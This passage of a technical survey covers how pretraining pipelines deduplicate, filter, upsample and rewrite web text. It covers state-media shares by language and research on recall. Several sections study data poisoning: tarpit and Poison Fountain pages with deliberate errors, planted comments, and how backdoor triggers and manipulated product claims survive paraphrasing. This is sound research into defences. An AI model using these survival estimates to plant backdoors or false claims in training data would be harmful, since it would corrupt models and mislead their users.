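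*What's In My Big Data?* (2024), by Elazar and colleagues, is another audit of published corpora. *Wieszcz-XIX* cites it for the high duplication such audits routinely find, but reports a much lower rate in its own collection of old Polish texts. MinHash removed only 418 of the 298,102 documents, which made up 0.225% of the text. Typical duplicates were a scanned book uploaded three times, or a newspaper issue that libraries had catalogued under several numbers. The developers call the figure a lower bound because their settings miss nearly a quarter of pairs with a similarity of 0.8.

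### Removal rates in recent corpora

Duplication rates are much higher when developers combine many snapshots. The Olmo web pool, drawn from 104 snapshots, held 38.7 billion documents after rule-based filtering. According to *Olmo 3*, whole-document hashing removed 67% of them, leaving 12.8 billion. MinHash then removed 23% of the remainder, leaving 9.8 billion. Removing repeated passages cut the remaining text by 14% but eliminated few whole documents, leaving 9.7 billion.

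Together the three stages removed 75% of the documents, and hashing accounted for about 89% of the removals. On average, each distinct text appeared three times in the pool, or about four times if near-duplicates are counted. The developers attribute the duplication to repeated crawls of the same sites, near-copies on different pages and boilerplate, but don't give a figure for each. Repeated crawls are probably the largest source, since the pool contains 104 snapshots.

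The developers also state that the passage search keeps at least one occurrence of each repeated passage, so a reprint should not cause the original to be deleted too. The wording about deleting "all individual occurrences" had left that possibility open.

The MinHash figure probably leaves out many near-copies. The developers divided the pool into 32 parts, called shards, and ran MinHash on each one separately. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) notes the same limitation in searches for repeated passages, where software never compares copies in different shards. If documents go to shards at random, *n* near-copies of a text occupy this many shards on average:

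32 × (1 − (31/32)ⁿ)

Even perfect matching within each shard would leave one near-copy in every shard that contained any. With random sharding, ten near-copies would leave 8.7 pages on average, and a hundred would leave about 31. The earlier estimate, that MinHash would reduce ten copies of a wire story to about 1.4, assumed that the software compares all the pages with one another. Under random sharding, most small groups of reprints would survive, and the 23% would come mainly from very large groups. If the developers instead put similar documents in the same shard, the software would catch many more near-copies. Identical copies cannot survive this way, because the hashing stage covered the whole pool.

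The share of documents removed as exact copies can depend heavily on how much of the corpus is compared at once. *K2-V2* (2025) describes a language model from another open project, trained on a corpus called TxT360 that combines 99 Common Crawl snapshots with curated sources. Exact matching removed about 17% of the documents and left 40.21 billion. The developers call this stage "local", which presumably means that it compared documents only within parts of the corpus, such as single snapshots. That would explain most of the gap between 17% and the 67% for Olmo. The developers then searched for near-duplicates across the entire corpus, including the curated sources.

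Memory also limits how much data can be deduplicated together. *FLUX* used one Bloom filter for two snapshots together and removed about 34% of the data. According to the paper, all 116 snapshots then available would have needed several filters because the word sequences would not fit in memory. Unless those filters shared records, each would miss copies of text recorded only by another.

The table gives the main duplication rates, some as shares of documents and others as shares of text. When a pipeline has several stages, each stage's rate applies to what remained after the previous one.

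| Text | Source | Method | Documents compared | Share identified or removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | Lee and colleagues | MinHash | One snapshot, after earlier removal | 3.04% of documents |
| C4 | Lee and colleagues | Repeated passages | One snapshot, after earlier removal | 7.18% of tokens |
| RealNews | Lee and colleagues | MinHash | Whole corpus, after earlier removal | 13.63% of documents |
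| RealNews | Lee and colleagues | Repeated passages | Whole corpus, after earlier removal | 19.4% of tokens |
| English Wikipedia | Lee and colleagues | MinHash | Whole corpus | 0.39% of documents |
| Web pages | *Olmo 3* | Whole-document hash | 104 snapshots together | 67% of documents |
| Web pages | *Olmo 3* | MinHash | Within each of 32 shards | 23% of documents |
| Web pages | *Olmo 3* | Repeated passages | Within each of 57 shards | 14% of bytes |
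| Academic PDFs | *Olmo 3* | MinHash | 160 million documents | 2.3% of documents |
| Web pages and curated text | *K2-V2* | Exact matching | "Local" parts of the corpus | About 17% of documents |
| Web pages | *CuraWeb* | Exact matching | Pool of 184.9 billion | 78% of documents |
| Web pages | Beam report | Whole-document hash | Pool of 245 billion | 60% of documents |
| Web pages | *FLUX* | Bloom filter | Two snapshots together | About 34% of bytes |
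| FineWeb | Penedo and colleagues | MinHash | Within each snapshot | 44% of tokens |
| FineWeb | Penedo and colleagues | MinHash | 96 snapshots together | 89% of tokens |
| Polish texts from before 1918 | *Wieszcz-XIX* | MinHash | Whole corpus | 0.225% of bytes |

### Why FineWeb keeps copies from different snapshots

The two FineWeb rates show the effect of scope most clearly, because the starting text and the MinHash settings were the same. Filtering left about 36 trillion tokens from 96 snapshots. Removing near-duplicates within each snapshot left 20 trillion, while removing them across all snapshots left 4 trillion.

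Penedo and colleagues first removed near-duplicates across snapshots. They started with the newest snapshot and worked backwards, removing any page that matched one they had already processed. The oldest snapshots lost up to 90% of their text. The team then trained a model with 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens of the remaining text. On standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, it did little better than a model trained without any near-duplicate removal. Both were far behind a model trained on RefinedWeb, an earlier web corpus.

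To find out why, the developers examined one snapshot from late 2013. Removing duplicates across snapshots had kept about 31 billion of its tokens and discarded about 460 billion. They removed duplicates within the discarded text, which left 171 billion tokens, and trained one model on this text and another on the kept text. The model trained on the discarded text did better. When they read samples, they found more adverts, incoherent lists of keywords and badly formatted text in the kept part.

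Their explanation is that removing duplicates across snapshots increases the share of the corpus made up of low-quality pages that have no duplicates. Suppose a corpus has 100 good pages, each captured in ten snapshots, and 100 junk pages, each captured once. Good pages make up 91% of the captures. If the software keeps one capture of each page, their share falls to 50%, even though every good page is still in the corpus.

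The developers also suggest that removing duplicates helps mainly by shrinking groups of hundreds of thousands of documents, and that it can do harm when it shrinks groups of fewer than about 100, roughly the number of snapshots. A model trained on the 20 trillion tokens left after removing duplicates within each snapshot matched the RefinedWeb model. The developers then tried four lighter ways of removing duplicates across snapshots, such as keeping one page per address or one copy of each line, but all four made the models worse.

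This is good evidence that removing duplicates across snapshots, with no other change, worsened this corpus, but it is weaker evidence about full-scale training. A sample of 350 billion tokens is less than 2% of the 20 trillion, so a page with 100 copies in the corpus would appear fewer than two times in the sample on average. The developers illustrate this with a simulation in which 100 snapshots are identical. A sample of a billion tokens contains almost no repeats, while in a sample of a trillion, most documents appear several times. The experiments therefore could not test the effect of training on most of the corpus, where a model would read many pages dozens of times.

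Later projects have also used the wider scope successfully. In FineWeb2, Penedo and colleagues found that it generally improved models in the nine languages they tested, though by varying amounts. They recorded the size of each group of duplicates so that they could restore some repetition later. In their French data, quality filters removed an above-average share of pages without duplicates, which partly supports the earlier explanation. But the filters also removed an above-average share of the most heavily duplicated pages, so more copies do not always mean better text.

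Test scores give developers little reason to prefer one matching method over another. Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2025), in *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)*, compared four ways of removing duplicates by training a model on each result. Average scores ranged from 47.8% to 49.2%, with the best and worst both coming from Bloom filters with different settings, and combinations of exact matching and MinHash falling in between. Two developers with similar model scores could therefore have left very different numbers of copies in their training data.

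### What scope does to a reprinted article

FineWeb's rule keeps at most one copy of a text per snapshot, if the software detects every copy. Reprints still add exposures because they raise the number of snapshots that contain at least one copy.

Suppose an article and nine verbatim reprints stay online for 20 snapshots. Each page independently has a 10% chance of being in any given snapshot, and only duplicate removal discards captured pages. The original appears in two snapshots on average. Each snapshot has a 65% chance of containing at least one of the ten pages, so the text appears in 13 of the 20 snapshots on average.

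| Documents compared | Exposures, original alone | Exposures, with nine reprints | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 20.0 | 10 |
| Within each snapshot | 2.0 | 13.0 | 6.5 |
| Across all snapshots | 0.88 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

If duplicates are removed across all snapshots, the reprints add almost nothing, because the original alone has an 88% chance of being captured at least once in 20 attempts. If duplicates are removed only within each snapshot, the reprints multiply the article's exposures by 6.5. In reality, captures are not independent, because the crawler favours some addresses. Reprints add nothing either way if the original is on a site that the crawler always captures, and they add most if it is on a site that the crawler seldom visits.

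### Repeat captures of state media

The best measurement of repeat captures for a single kind of text comes from a study of state media. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb and FineWeb2 for pages from outlets that governments own, run or heavily influence. They took the outlets from State Media Monitor, a database that rates the independence of such media, and checked the web addresses by hand. The resulting dataset, WorldStateMedia, has 118 million articles in 114 languages, all of which had passed the corpora's filters and duplicate removal.

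When the researchers kept only the latest capture from each address, the total fell to 58 million. Nearly all of the reduction was in English:

| Part of the dataset | All captures | One per address | Captures per address |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, from FineWeb | 79 million | 21 million | 3.8 |
| Other languages, from FineWeb2 | 39 million | 37 million | 1.05 |

The difference is probably because FineWeb removes near-duplicates only within each snapshot, while FineWeb2 removes them across snapshots. A developer who combines the two corpora without adjusting for this would train on the average English state media article about 3.6 times as often as on the average one in another language.

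The text at a web address can change, so some repeat captures could have been new articles. To check, Li and colleagues compared the text of 3,000 articles with repeated addresses. It was identical in 59% of cases, and the rest differed only slightly, in headers, footers or layout. Almost all the repeats are therefore copies of the same article.

Counting addresses misses copies on other domains. If 50 newspapers reprint a story from the Russian state agency TASS, their pages do not count towards the 3.8, and most would not be in the dataset at all because the newspapers are not state media. The 3.8 therefore measures repeated capture, not syndication. Repeated capture raises a text's weight but not its amplification factor, because the crawler would return to the original page even if nobody had reprinted it.

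Repeat captures also gave state media little advantage over other English pages. When Penedo and colleagues kept only one page per address across FineWeb, they removed 71.5% of the tokens, which implies about 3.5 captures per address. The comparison is rough because this figure counts tokens, while the state media figure counts articles. But if nearly everything in a corpus appears three or four times, repetition exposes a model to a state media article more often without much increasing the article's share of the training data.

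### State media by language

State media makes up about 0.2% to 0.6% of the English web pages in each snapshot. The share is far higher in some languages with little text online. The next table lists the 14 languages where it is highest, followed by three larger languages for comparison. "Controlled" outlets are those whose editorial decisions the state controls, according to State Media Monitor's 2025 ratings.

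| Language | State media, share of all pages | Controlled outlets, share of state media pages |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Turkmen | 8.3% | 62.8% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Serbian, Latin script | 7.0% | 95.5% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 2.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |
| Amharic | 6.5% | 43.7% |
| Scottish Gaelic | 6.4% | 0% |
| Pashto | 5.9% | 31.2% |
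| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |
| Kazakh | 5.3% | 68.0% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic script | 5.1% | 99.9% |
| Turkish | 3.4% | 91.4% |
| Russian | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Chinese | 0.2% | 74.8% |

A high share can come from a modest number of pages. FineWeb2 has 166,000 pages in Uyghur, so a 17.8% share is about 30,000 pages. That many pages would be about 0.01% of a single English snapshot in FineWeb. Because FineWeb2 removes near-duplicates across snapshots, repeat captures of a page should have little effect on these shares.

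The shares do not measure propaganda, because public broadcasters account for all the state media in Māori and Scottish Gaelic, and controlled outlets also publish sports results and weather reports. A "controlled" outlet can be controlled by a government outside the place where people speak the language. For example, the category includes the U.S. Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America and Radio Free Asia. In some languages, part of the remaining share comes from unrated outlets.

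### The shift towards controlled outlets in English

Among English state media pages, controlled outlets' share rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in mid-2025, with two main jumps. The first came in late 2016, when the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled while the number from independent outlets held steady. The second began around the start of 2024, when the share went from about 70% to about 80%, and continued into 2025. This time the number of independent pages fell several-fold, while the number of controlled pages changed much less.

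Li and colleagues attribute the second jump to publishers who opted out of web crawling. They infer this from the page counts, and it fits the growing number of news sites that block crawlers. Independent broadcasters would have left state-controlled outlets with a larger share of what remained by withdrawing their articles.

Some of the rise depends on how the researchers labelled the outlets. They applied State Media Monitor's 2025 ratings to every year, and those ratings had moved the U.S. Agency for Global Media from independent to controlled. This change matters because the United States supplies more English pages in the dataset than any other country. With the 2022 ratings, the rise is still large, from 33% to 82%.

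The 93% is a share of state media pages, which fell from 0.36% of FineWeb's English pages in 2013 to 0.19% in 2025. Multiplying the shares gives controlled outlets about 0.14% of all English pages in 2013 and 0.18% in 2025, with a peak of nearly 0.4% in early 2017. Independent state media fell from about 0.22% to 0.01%. Controlled outlets therefore gained little weight overall, but recent snapshots would give a model far less training text from public broadcasters that might contradict them.

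Opposing governments can be represented just as unevenly. The dataset has 8.26 million English pages from Russian state media and 160,000 from Ukrainian state media, a ratio of about 52 to 1. When Li and colleagues extracted factual statements from English articles by a smaller set of controlled outlets, Russian outlets supplied 95–99% of the statements on most topics about Crimea. Coverage in the two countries' own languages was much more balanced.

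Li and colleagues tested retrieval, in which a model searches a collection of documents before answering, and did not train a model on these articles. They asked four models 720 questions about disputed territories and compared the answers with Wikipedia. State media made the models' English answers agree less with Wikipedia in 8 of 16 settings and more in 2. Answers to the same question in different languages were more consistent when the model could search state media from all the countries claiming a territory than from only one.

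## How filtering, upsampling and synthetic rewriting change a text's weight

Duplicate removal leaves at least one copy of a text in the pool but doesn't determine how often a model trains on that copy. Developers also filter out pages that look low-quality, repeat the ones that look good, and increasingly use language models to rewrite pages. In the weight formula, filtering changes *p*, repetition changes *u*, and rewriting adds versions that were never on the web.

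### One article on different pages

A filter scores each page separately, based on all the text the extraction software kept, including anything the site added to the article. The same article can therefore pass on one site and fail on another.

Filtering can raise the amplification factor above the number of copies. Suppose an article first appears on an obscure site, where it has a 5% chance of passing the filters, and nine better sites reprint it, each with a 30% chance. If a crawler stores all ten pages and nobody removes duplicates, the article's weight is 0.05 + 9 × 0.3 = 2.75, or 55 times the weight of the original alone. If the software instead keeps only one of the copies that pass, and the pages pass or fail independently, the article has a 96% chance of being included and the factor is about 19.

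Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, measured how much a page's layout affects whether filters keep it. They copied the layout of a tarpit, a tool website owners use to trap AI crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. They then filled it with machine-generated text and ran the pages through reconstructions of published pipelines. FineWeb's pipeline kept 91.9% of the pages, but only 16.4% when the paragraphs had no closing punctuation. Raising the number of links per page from 5 to 60 made no difference to FineWeb, whose extraction software discards lists of links as navigation, but it cut the share of pages C4's pipeline kept from 49.2% to 28.6%.

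A mirror that adds a long menu could thus lose its copy in one developer's pipeline and keep it in another's.

### Text on other people's pages

A comment's chance of surviving filtering depends even more on the page around it. Graf and colleagues' estimate for simulated comments, which they call HalfLife, is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%. The last factor, the chance that a page passes the filters, is the product of three rates: rule-based filters kept 28.8% of the pages, language filters kept 40.4% of those, and quality filters kept 47.1% of the pages that passed both.

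Pages with their original comments passed at 7.2%, which the researchers do not consider significantly different from 5.5%. Having a language model revise the comments over several rounds, with the filters' results as feedback, did not significantly raise the pass rate. Both results suggest that passing depends mostly on the host page. One simulated comment that passed contained the claim that gravity does not exist in Australia.

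Adding document-level duplicate removal did not change the comments' survival either. The comments are short, so two pages with the same comment still differ in nearly everything else, and software that compares whole documents is unlikely to match them. The comments are also too short for the passage search in *Olmo 3*. A Bloom filter on paragraphs, like the one in *DataComp-LM*, would be more likely to catch them.

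Graf and colleagues note that 0.13% is larger than Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in the Olmo pool, but the 0.13% is a share of crawled pages, while Wikipedia's is a share of filtered documents. Reaching 0.13% would also require a comment on every page that has a comment section. In a wider count, only 84,429 of 372,883 such pages (about 23%) accepted comments from people without an account. The estimate does not account for moderation either.

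They also tested adverts that outside networks place on publishers' pages, and this route failed. Of more than a million advert slots on 330,567 archived pages, 92.9% were empty placeholders and none contained a text advert. Like the Glassbridge articles, the adverts are missing because they load through JavaScript. When the researchers loaded 10,000 of the pages in a real browser, most slots filled, but three quarters of them held frames whose contents the surrounding page cannot read. Another 5.6% contained readable text, none of it written by advertisers. The test excludes sponsored articles, which publishers put into the page themselves and a crawler would store like any other article.

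### What filters measure

Filters remove a lot of text that is useless for training, but they judge it by its form. The Olmo developers, for instance, trained their quality classifier to separate ordinary web pages from examples of good text, such as chatbot conversations and answers from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum. A clearly written false explanation also resembles those examples.

For the CISPA study, Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses in August 2026 from Poison Fountain, a service that answers crawlers with text and program code containing deliberate errors. Of the 164 code files they checked by hand, 66.5% contained at least one defect, such as broken logic or a misused library function. They then ran all the code through the pipeline of StarCoder2, an open model for programming. The pipeline kept 93.6% of the Poison Fountain code, compared with 95.0% of unfiltered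 code from GitHub. Of the hand-checked files that passed, 65.2% were defective, so filtering barely changed the proportion.

The results for ordinary text varied widely between pipelines:

| Material | FineWeb | C4 | DataComp-LM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

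Only 28.1% of the unfiltered pages were in English, which lowers their rates. Real documentation, which Poison Fountain imitates, is a more informative comparison. FineWeb rejected nearly all of it, mostly because of a rule that most words must contain a letter. When the filters removed planted text, they did so because it looked like documentation. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the pipelines select documents by format and do not check whether the content is correct.

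They also looked for this material in a finished corpus. Two Common Crawl crawls held 36 captures of pages from a tarpit called Nepenthes, and the researchers searched the parts of FineWeb built from those crawls. They found one tarpit page among more than 443 million documents. This is about what they expected from their tests, in which FineWeb's filters kept 3.0% of the archived Nepenthes pages. One page of nonsense is a negligible dose, but finding it helps check that the laboratory estimates hold for a released corpus.

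StarCoder2 trains on code repositories, but Poison Fountain sends its output to web crawlers, so the code result, unlike the tarpit result, depends on somebody putting the faulty code into a public repository. The researchers did not train a model on any of it.

A copied false article therefore has about the same *p* as a copied true one of the same quality. Filters may even favour copied text. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) found that quality filtering leaves a corpus biased towards documents with many near-copies. The share of near-duplicates also grows with the size of the crawl. In the filtered DataComp-LM corpus, it was 33% for a smaller pool and 83% for a pool 20 times as large.

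### Repeating the better pages

A page that passes the filters may be used several times. The simplest form of upsampling is to train on a good collection more than once, and each full pass is called an epoch. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a typical scheme, which repeats the highest-quality web pages for several epochs and excludes the large medium-quality collections. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) also weights its sources by estimated quality.

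Fang and colleagues trained models for ten epochs on the top 10% of a corpus, as scored by a classifier. With a training setting adjusted for the repetition, these models did better than models trained on the whole corpus once, for the same total number of tokens. The average page in the whole corpus therefore had a weight of 1 in both cases, but filtering and repetition gave one page in ten a weight of 10 and the rest a weight of 0.

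The Olmo developers vary repetition more gradually. They sort web pages into 24 topics, rank the pages within each topic by quality, and divide each ranking into 20 equal tiers. They then use a curve to set how often each tier appears. In their example, they discard the bottom 40% and repeat the top 5% seven times. A political article is therefore ranked only against other political pages.

The average number of exposures differs greatly between sources. Dividing the tokens in the final Olmo mix by the tokens in the pool gives:

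| Source | Tokens in pool | Tokens in mix | Average exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 0.83 |
| GitHub code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 3.0 |
| arXiv papers | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 2.4 |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 4.5 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.68 |

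A passage in the code collection gets about five times as many exposures as one in the web pool. A Wikipedia passage gets less than one exposure on average, which is surprising given Wikipedia's reputation, although the web pool may also contain copies of its articles.

### Using the number of copies as a quality signal

Upsampling by quality ignores how often a text appeared on the web. Some developers instead count the copies of a text, remove all but one, and use the count to decide how often to repeat the text. They reason that people tend to copy things worth reading and that crawlers keep returning to good sites.

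There is some evidence for this. Fang and colleagues drew samples of equal size from the filtered DataComp-LM corpus and trained a model with 7 billion parameters on each. These are the average scores on 22 tasks:

| How they drew the sample | Score |
|---|---|
| Keep or drop whole groups of copies, preserving the corpus's duplication | 34.1 |
| Remove near-duplicates, then sample at random | 41.7 |
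| Sample at random from the corpus as it is | 44.4 |
| Keep only texts with at least seven copies, then use one copy of each | 45.8 |

Texts with many copies were better training material, but training on the copies did harm. Copy count is also unreliable by itself, since a sample that ranked documents only by copy count scored just 41.7. Ranking each document by the worse of its copy count and its classifier score gave the best result, 46.1.

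Tang, Ranjan and colleagues (2024) used the number of copies of each text to decide how much to upsample it in *TxT360*, the corpus later used for K2-V2. Removing duplicates left about 5 trillion tokens, which they upsampled to more than 15 trillion for training. According to the FineWeb2 paper by Penedo and colleagues, a text with 2 to 5 copies appears three times, one with 6 to 100 copies five times, one with 101 to 1,000 eight times, and one with more than 1,000 ten times.

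Penedo and colleagues object that this favours the most copied texts, which they found to be worse than average. Their own method, rehydration, bases the weights on the share of documents that the quality filters remove at each number of copies. The number with the lowest removal rate gets a weight of 10, any number with an above-average rate gets 1, and the rest fall in between. In most languages they checked, as already described for French, the filters removed both unique and heavily copied pages at above-average rates, so texts with a moderate number of copies gain the most weight. They report that rehydration improved models considerably.

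*Fine PT-PT Web* uses a simpler version in which weights rise with the number of copies but stop rising for very large groups, which are usually spam or boilerplate. The developers store the weights with the documents and let users decide whether to apply them.

### From 200 copies to one, and back up

Suppose a crawl contains 200 verbatim copies of an article, all 200 pass the filters, and the developer keeps only one. The table compares the article's weight with the weight it would have had if only the original page had existed.

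| What the developer does | Exposures, 200 copies | Exposures, original alone | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps every copy | 200 | 1 | 200 |
| Keeps one copy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Keeps one, and repeats the top quality tier seven times | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| Keeps one, and applies the TxT360 weights | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Keeps one, and applies FineWeb2 weights, if 200 is the best-scoring number | 10 | 1 | 10 |
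| Keeps one, and applies FineWeb2 weights, if 200 has an above-average removal rate | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The third row assumes that the article is in the top 5% of its topic. Repetition then multiplies its weight by seven but leaves the amplification factor at 1, because the original page would have received the same seven exposures without any mirrors. The copy-count rules do increase a mirrored article's weight, but by much less than keeping every copy would. Under the TxT360 weights, an article with 5,000 copies gets only ten exposures.

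Real copy counts include repeat captures of the same page as well as mirrors, which lowers the factor by which mirroring raises a text's weight. Tang and colleagues publish a sample record of a blog post about LG televisions, with 166 copies from 57 snapshots. If the crawler stored each page once in every snapshot, about three pages would produce that many copies. The original alone would then have 57 copies and a weight of 5. All 166 copies give the text a weight of 8, so the copies on other pages multiply the weight by 1.6.

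A page count also does not show who runs the pages. It is the same whether ten newspapers each choose to reprint an article or one owner posts it on ten mirrors. Combining the count with a quality score, as Fang and colleagues do, helps against junk pages but would not help much against a well-written article.

### Rewriting by developers

Developers now also use language models to make new versions of web pages in other styles, because they can train on more good text than the web supplies. A method called WRAP established this practice in 2024. According to *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026), it paraphrases pages in the style of Wikipedia or as questions and answers, then mixes the results with the real text. According to *WRAP++* (2026), the original method made pretraining about three times as fast. WRAP++ extends it by combining related documents in a single rewrite.

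NVIDIA applied the idea in its Nemotron-CC corpus with five prompts, which ask for question-and-answer pairs, a condensed version, a Wikipedia-style paraphrase, a passage of extracted knowledge and a list of facts. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes applying all five to medium-high-quality pages from 110 Common Crawl snapshots, which produced 2.1 trillion new tokens. Previously, NVIDIA had rewritten only the highest-quality pages. It also translated pages from nine languages into English and rewrote the best of them. A Russian or Chinese article can therefore enter an English training set in several wordings even if no one on the web has translated it. *MultiSynt/MT* translates in the other direction, starting from about 155 million high-quality English pages in Nemotron-CC.

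In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) compared many rewriting prompts and found that tables, tutorials, lists of frequently asked questions and mathematical word problems worked better than plain paraphrase. They used these four formats to build FinePhrase, a corpus of 486 billion tokens. A rewriting model with about a billion parameters did as well as much larger ones. A model that small probably lacks the knowledge to detect most false claims, and it is prompted to change the format, not to check the facts.

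The share of rewritten text in training data is likely to grow, at least for a while. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) estimated the best share for models of different sizes. For predicting general web text, it rose from under 10% for the smallest training runs to 32% for the largest, where the fitted curve levels off. For code and mathematics, it reached 100%.

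Rewriting can also readmit text that a filter would have discarded. REWIRE, for example, uses a model to improve low-quality pages until they are fit for training. If a page would otherwise have had a *p* of zero, any exposure to its claims comes from the rewrite.

### Which poison survives a rewrite

Graf and colleagues tested how rewriting affects four kinds of poisoned text. They inserted each kind into at least 250 pages that had passed all the filters, then had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini paraphrase the pages paragraph by paragraph in the style of Wikipedia, following the WRAP method.

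| Inserted text | What they looked for afterwards | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|
| A trigger followed by random characters | The trigger and the gibberish | 1.2% |
| A trigger followed by a repeat of the preceding text | The verbatim repetition | 1.0% |
| A trigger with an unsafe answer | The trigger | 6.7% |
| The same | The content of the answer | 70.0% |
| A claim that one company or product is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |

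The paraphrasing model almost always removed strings that no ordinary writer would produce, which backdoors usually depend on. It kept about two thirds of the manipulated claims, because a faithful paraphrase is supposed to keep claims. The result probably understates survival for a planted article, where the claim is the subject of the whole page and not a short comment on somebody else's page. It may overstate survival when text is rewritten into other formats, since a news article can be turned into a mathematical word problem without keeping its opinions.

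Rewriting also doesn't remove the original pages, and developers usually train on both the originals and the rewrites. Suppose a developer uses an original page once and adds five rewrites, and that the survival rates above apply to each rewrite. The expected number of exposures is then about 4.3 for a manipulated claim (1 + 5 × 0.653) and 1.06 for a gibberish backdoor (1 + 5 × 0.012).

The dose can fall as a share of the training data even when the number of exposures rises. If the developer rewrites every page in this way, and the rewrites are as long as the originals, the corpus grows sixfold. The claim's share of it falls by about 29% and the backdoor's by about 82%. But developers who rewrite only their better pages add much less text, so a claim on one of those pages can gain share as well as exposures.

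## What repeated and reworded text does to a model

The dose formula counts a text's hundredth exposure the same as its first, and its value for *s*, the weight of an altered copy, is still rough. Experiments are relevant to both points, but they measure two different effects. One is recall, in which a model reproduces a text's wording, and the other is usable knowledge, in which it can state the text's claim in other words, for instance when answering a question. A planted article must become usable knowledge to sway anyone, but most of the experiments measure recall.

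### Recall and the number of copies

The first broad measurements of how often models reproduce repeated text came in early 2022, in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) had models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters generate text without a prompt, then searched the output for 100-character runs from the training data. The models generated a run that occurred ten times in the data about 1,000 times as often as a run that occurred once. If the same relationship holds for any number of copies, the rate grows with the cube of that number, so a second copy multiplies it by eight. The rates were still low, and the models almost never reproduced text that had appeared only once. Deleting repeated passages from C4 before training reduced the amount of training text a model emitted by a factor of about 20.

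In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) gave each model the start of a passage from its training data and counted a success only if it produced the next 50 tokens exactly. In GPT-Neo, a family of open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, the success rate rose log-linearly with the number of copies, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. A model ten times larger scored 19 percentage points higher. Lengthening the prompt from 50 to 450 tokens raised the largest model's rate from 33% to 65%. The sample overrepresented heavily copied text, so the differences between these rates are more informative than the rates themselves.

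The cubic curve gets steeper with each copy while the logarithmic one gets flatter, partly because unprompted reproduction is so rare that its rate can still grow many times over, whereas a prompted success rate cannot pass 100%. Small gains in the probability of each token also produce large gains in exact reproduction, because every token has to be right. If a model gives each correct token a probability of 0.90, it produces 50 in a row about 0.5% of the time. At 0.95, it does so about 7.7% of the time, or about 15 times as often.

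A weakness of both studies is that nobody controlled which texts had many copies. Software licences, for example, are widely copied, but they may also be easy to predict without memorization. Carlini and colleagues checked for this with GPT-2 models, which had trained on different data. The GPT-2 models completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, so most of GPT-Neo's recall came from memorization.

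In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem by randomly choosing which texts to insert and how often. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text, after removing documents that already matched the inserted texts. The table shows how well the 1-billion-parameter model's probabilities separate inserted texts from unseen ones after training on 500 billion tokens. As before, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

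| Copies inserted | Book passages | Biographies | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A model that had trained on none of these texts scored between 0.46 and 0.55 by chance, so one copy had no detectable effect and four had a slight one at most. For book passages, the gain over chance was about 0.05 with 16 copies and 0.23 with 64, so each copy up to 64 added roughly the same small amount. Returns diminished sooner for the biographies, where four times the copies only doubled the gain.

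Adding up exposures, as the dose formula does, therefore approximates this kind of recall tolerably well until the score nears its ceiling. It works poorly for word-for-word output, which appears after more copies and more abruptly. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies of a Wikipedia passage measurably raised the probability of its wording, but exact completions only began to increase at 16 copies.

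### Dilution and forgetting

How much a model retains from repeated text depends on more than the number of copies, because the model partly forgets each text while training on others. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, inserted fictional facts at intervals during pretraining. Each exposure raised the probability the model gave to a fact, and later training on other text wore the gain away. This forgetting followed a power law, fast at first and then progressively slower. It affected both memory for a fact's wording and the ability to generalise from the fact, and it was faster in models trained on duplicated data.

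Wei and colleagues tested the effect of timing by confining all the inserted copies to one quarter of a training run. When the copies appeared in the first quarter, the finished model showed no memory of the texts. Copies confined to the last quarter led to more recall than the same number spread over the whole run. On nearly every test, recall also rose more slowly with the number of copies in the 500-billion-token corpus than in the 100-billion-token one.

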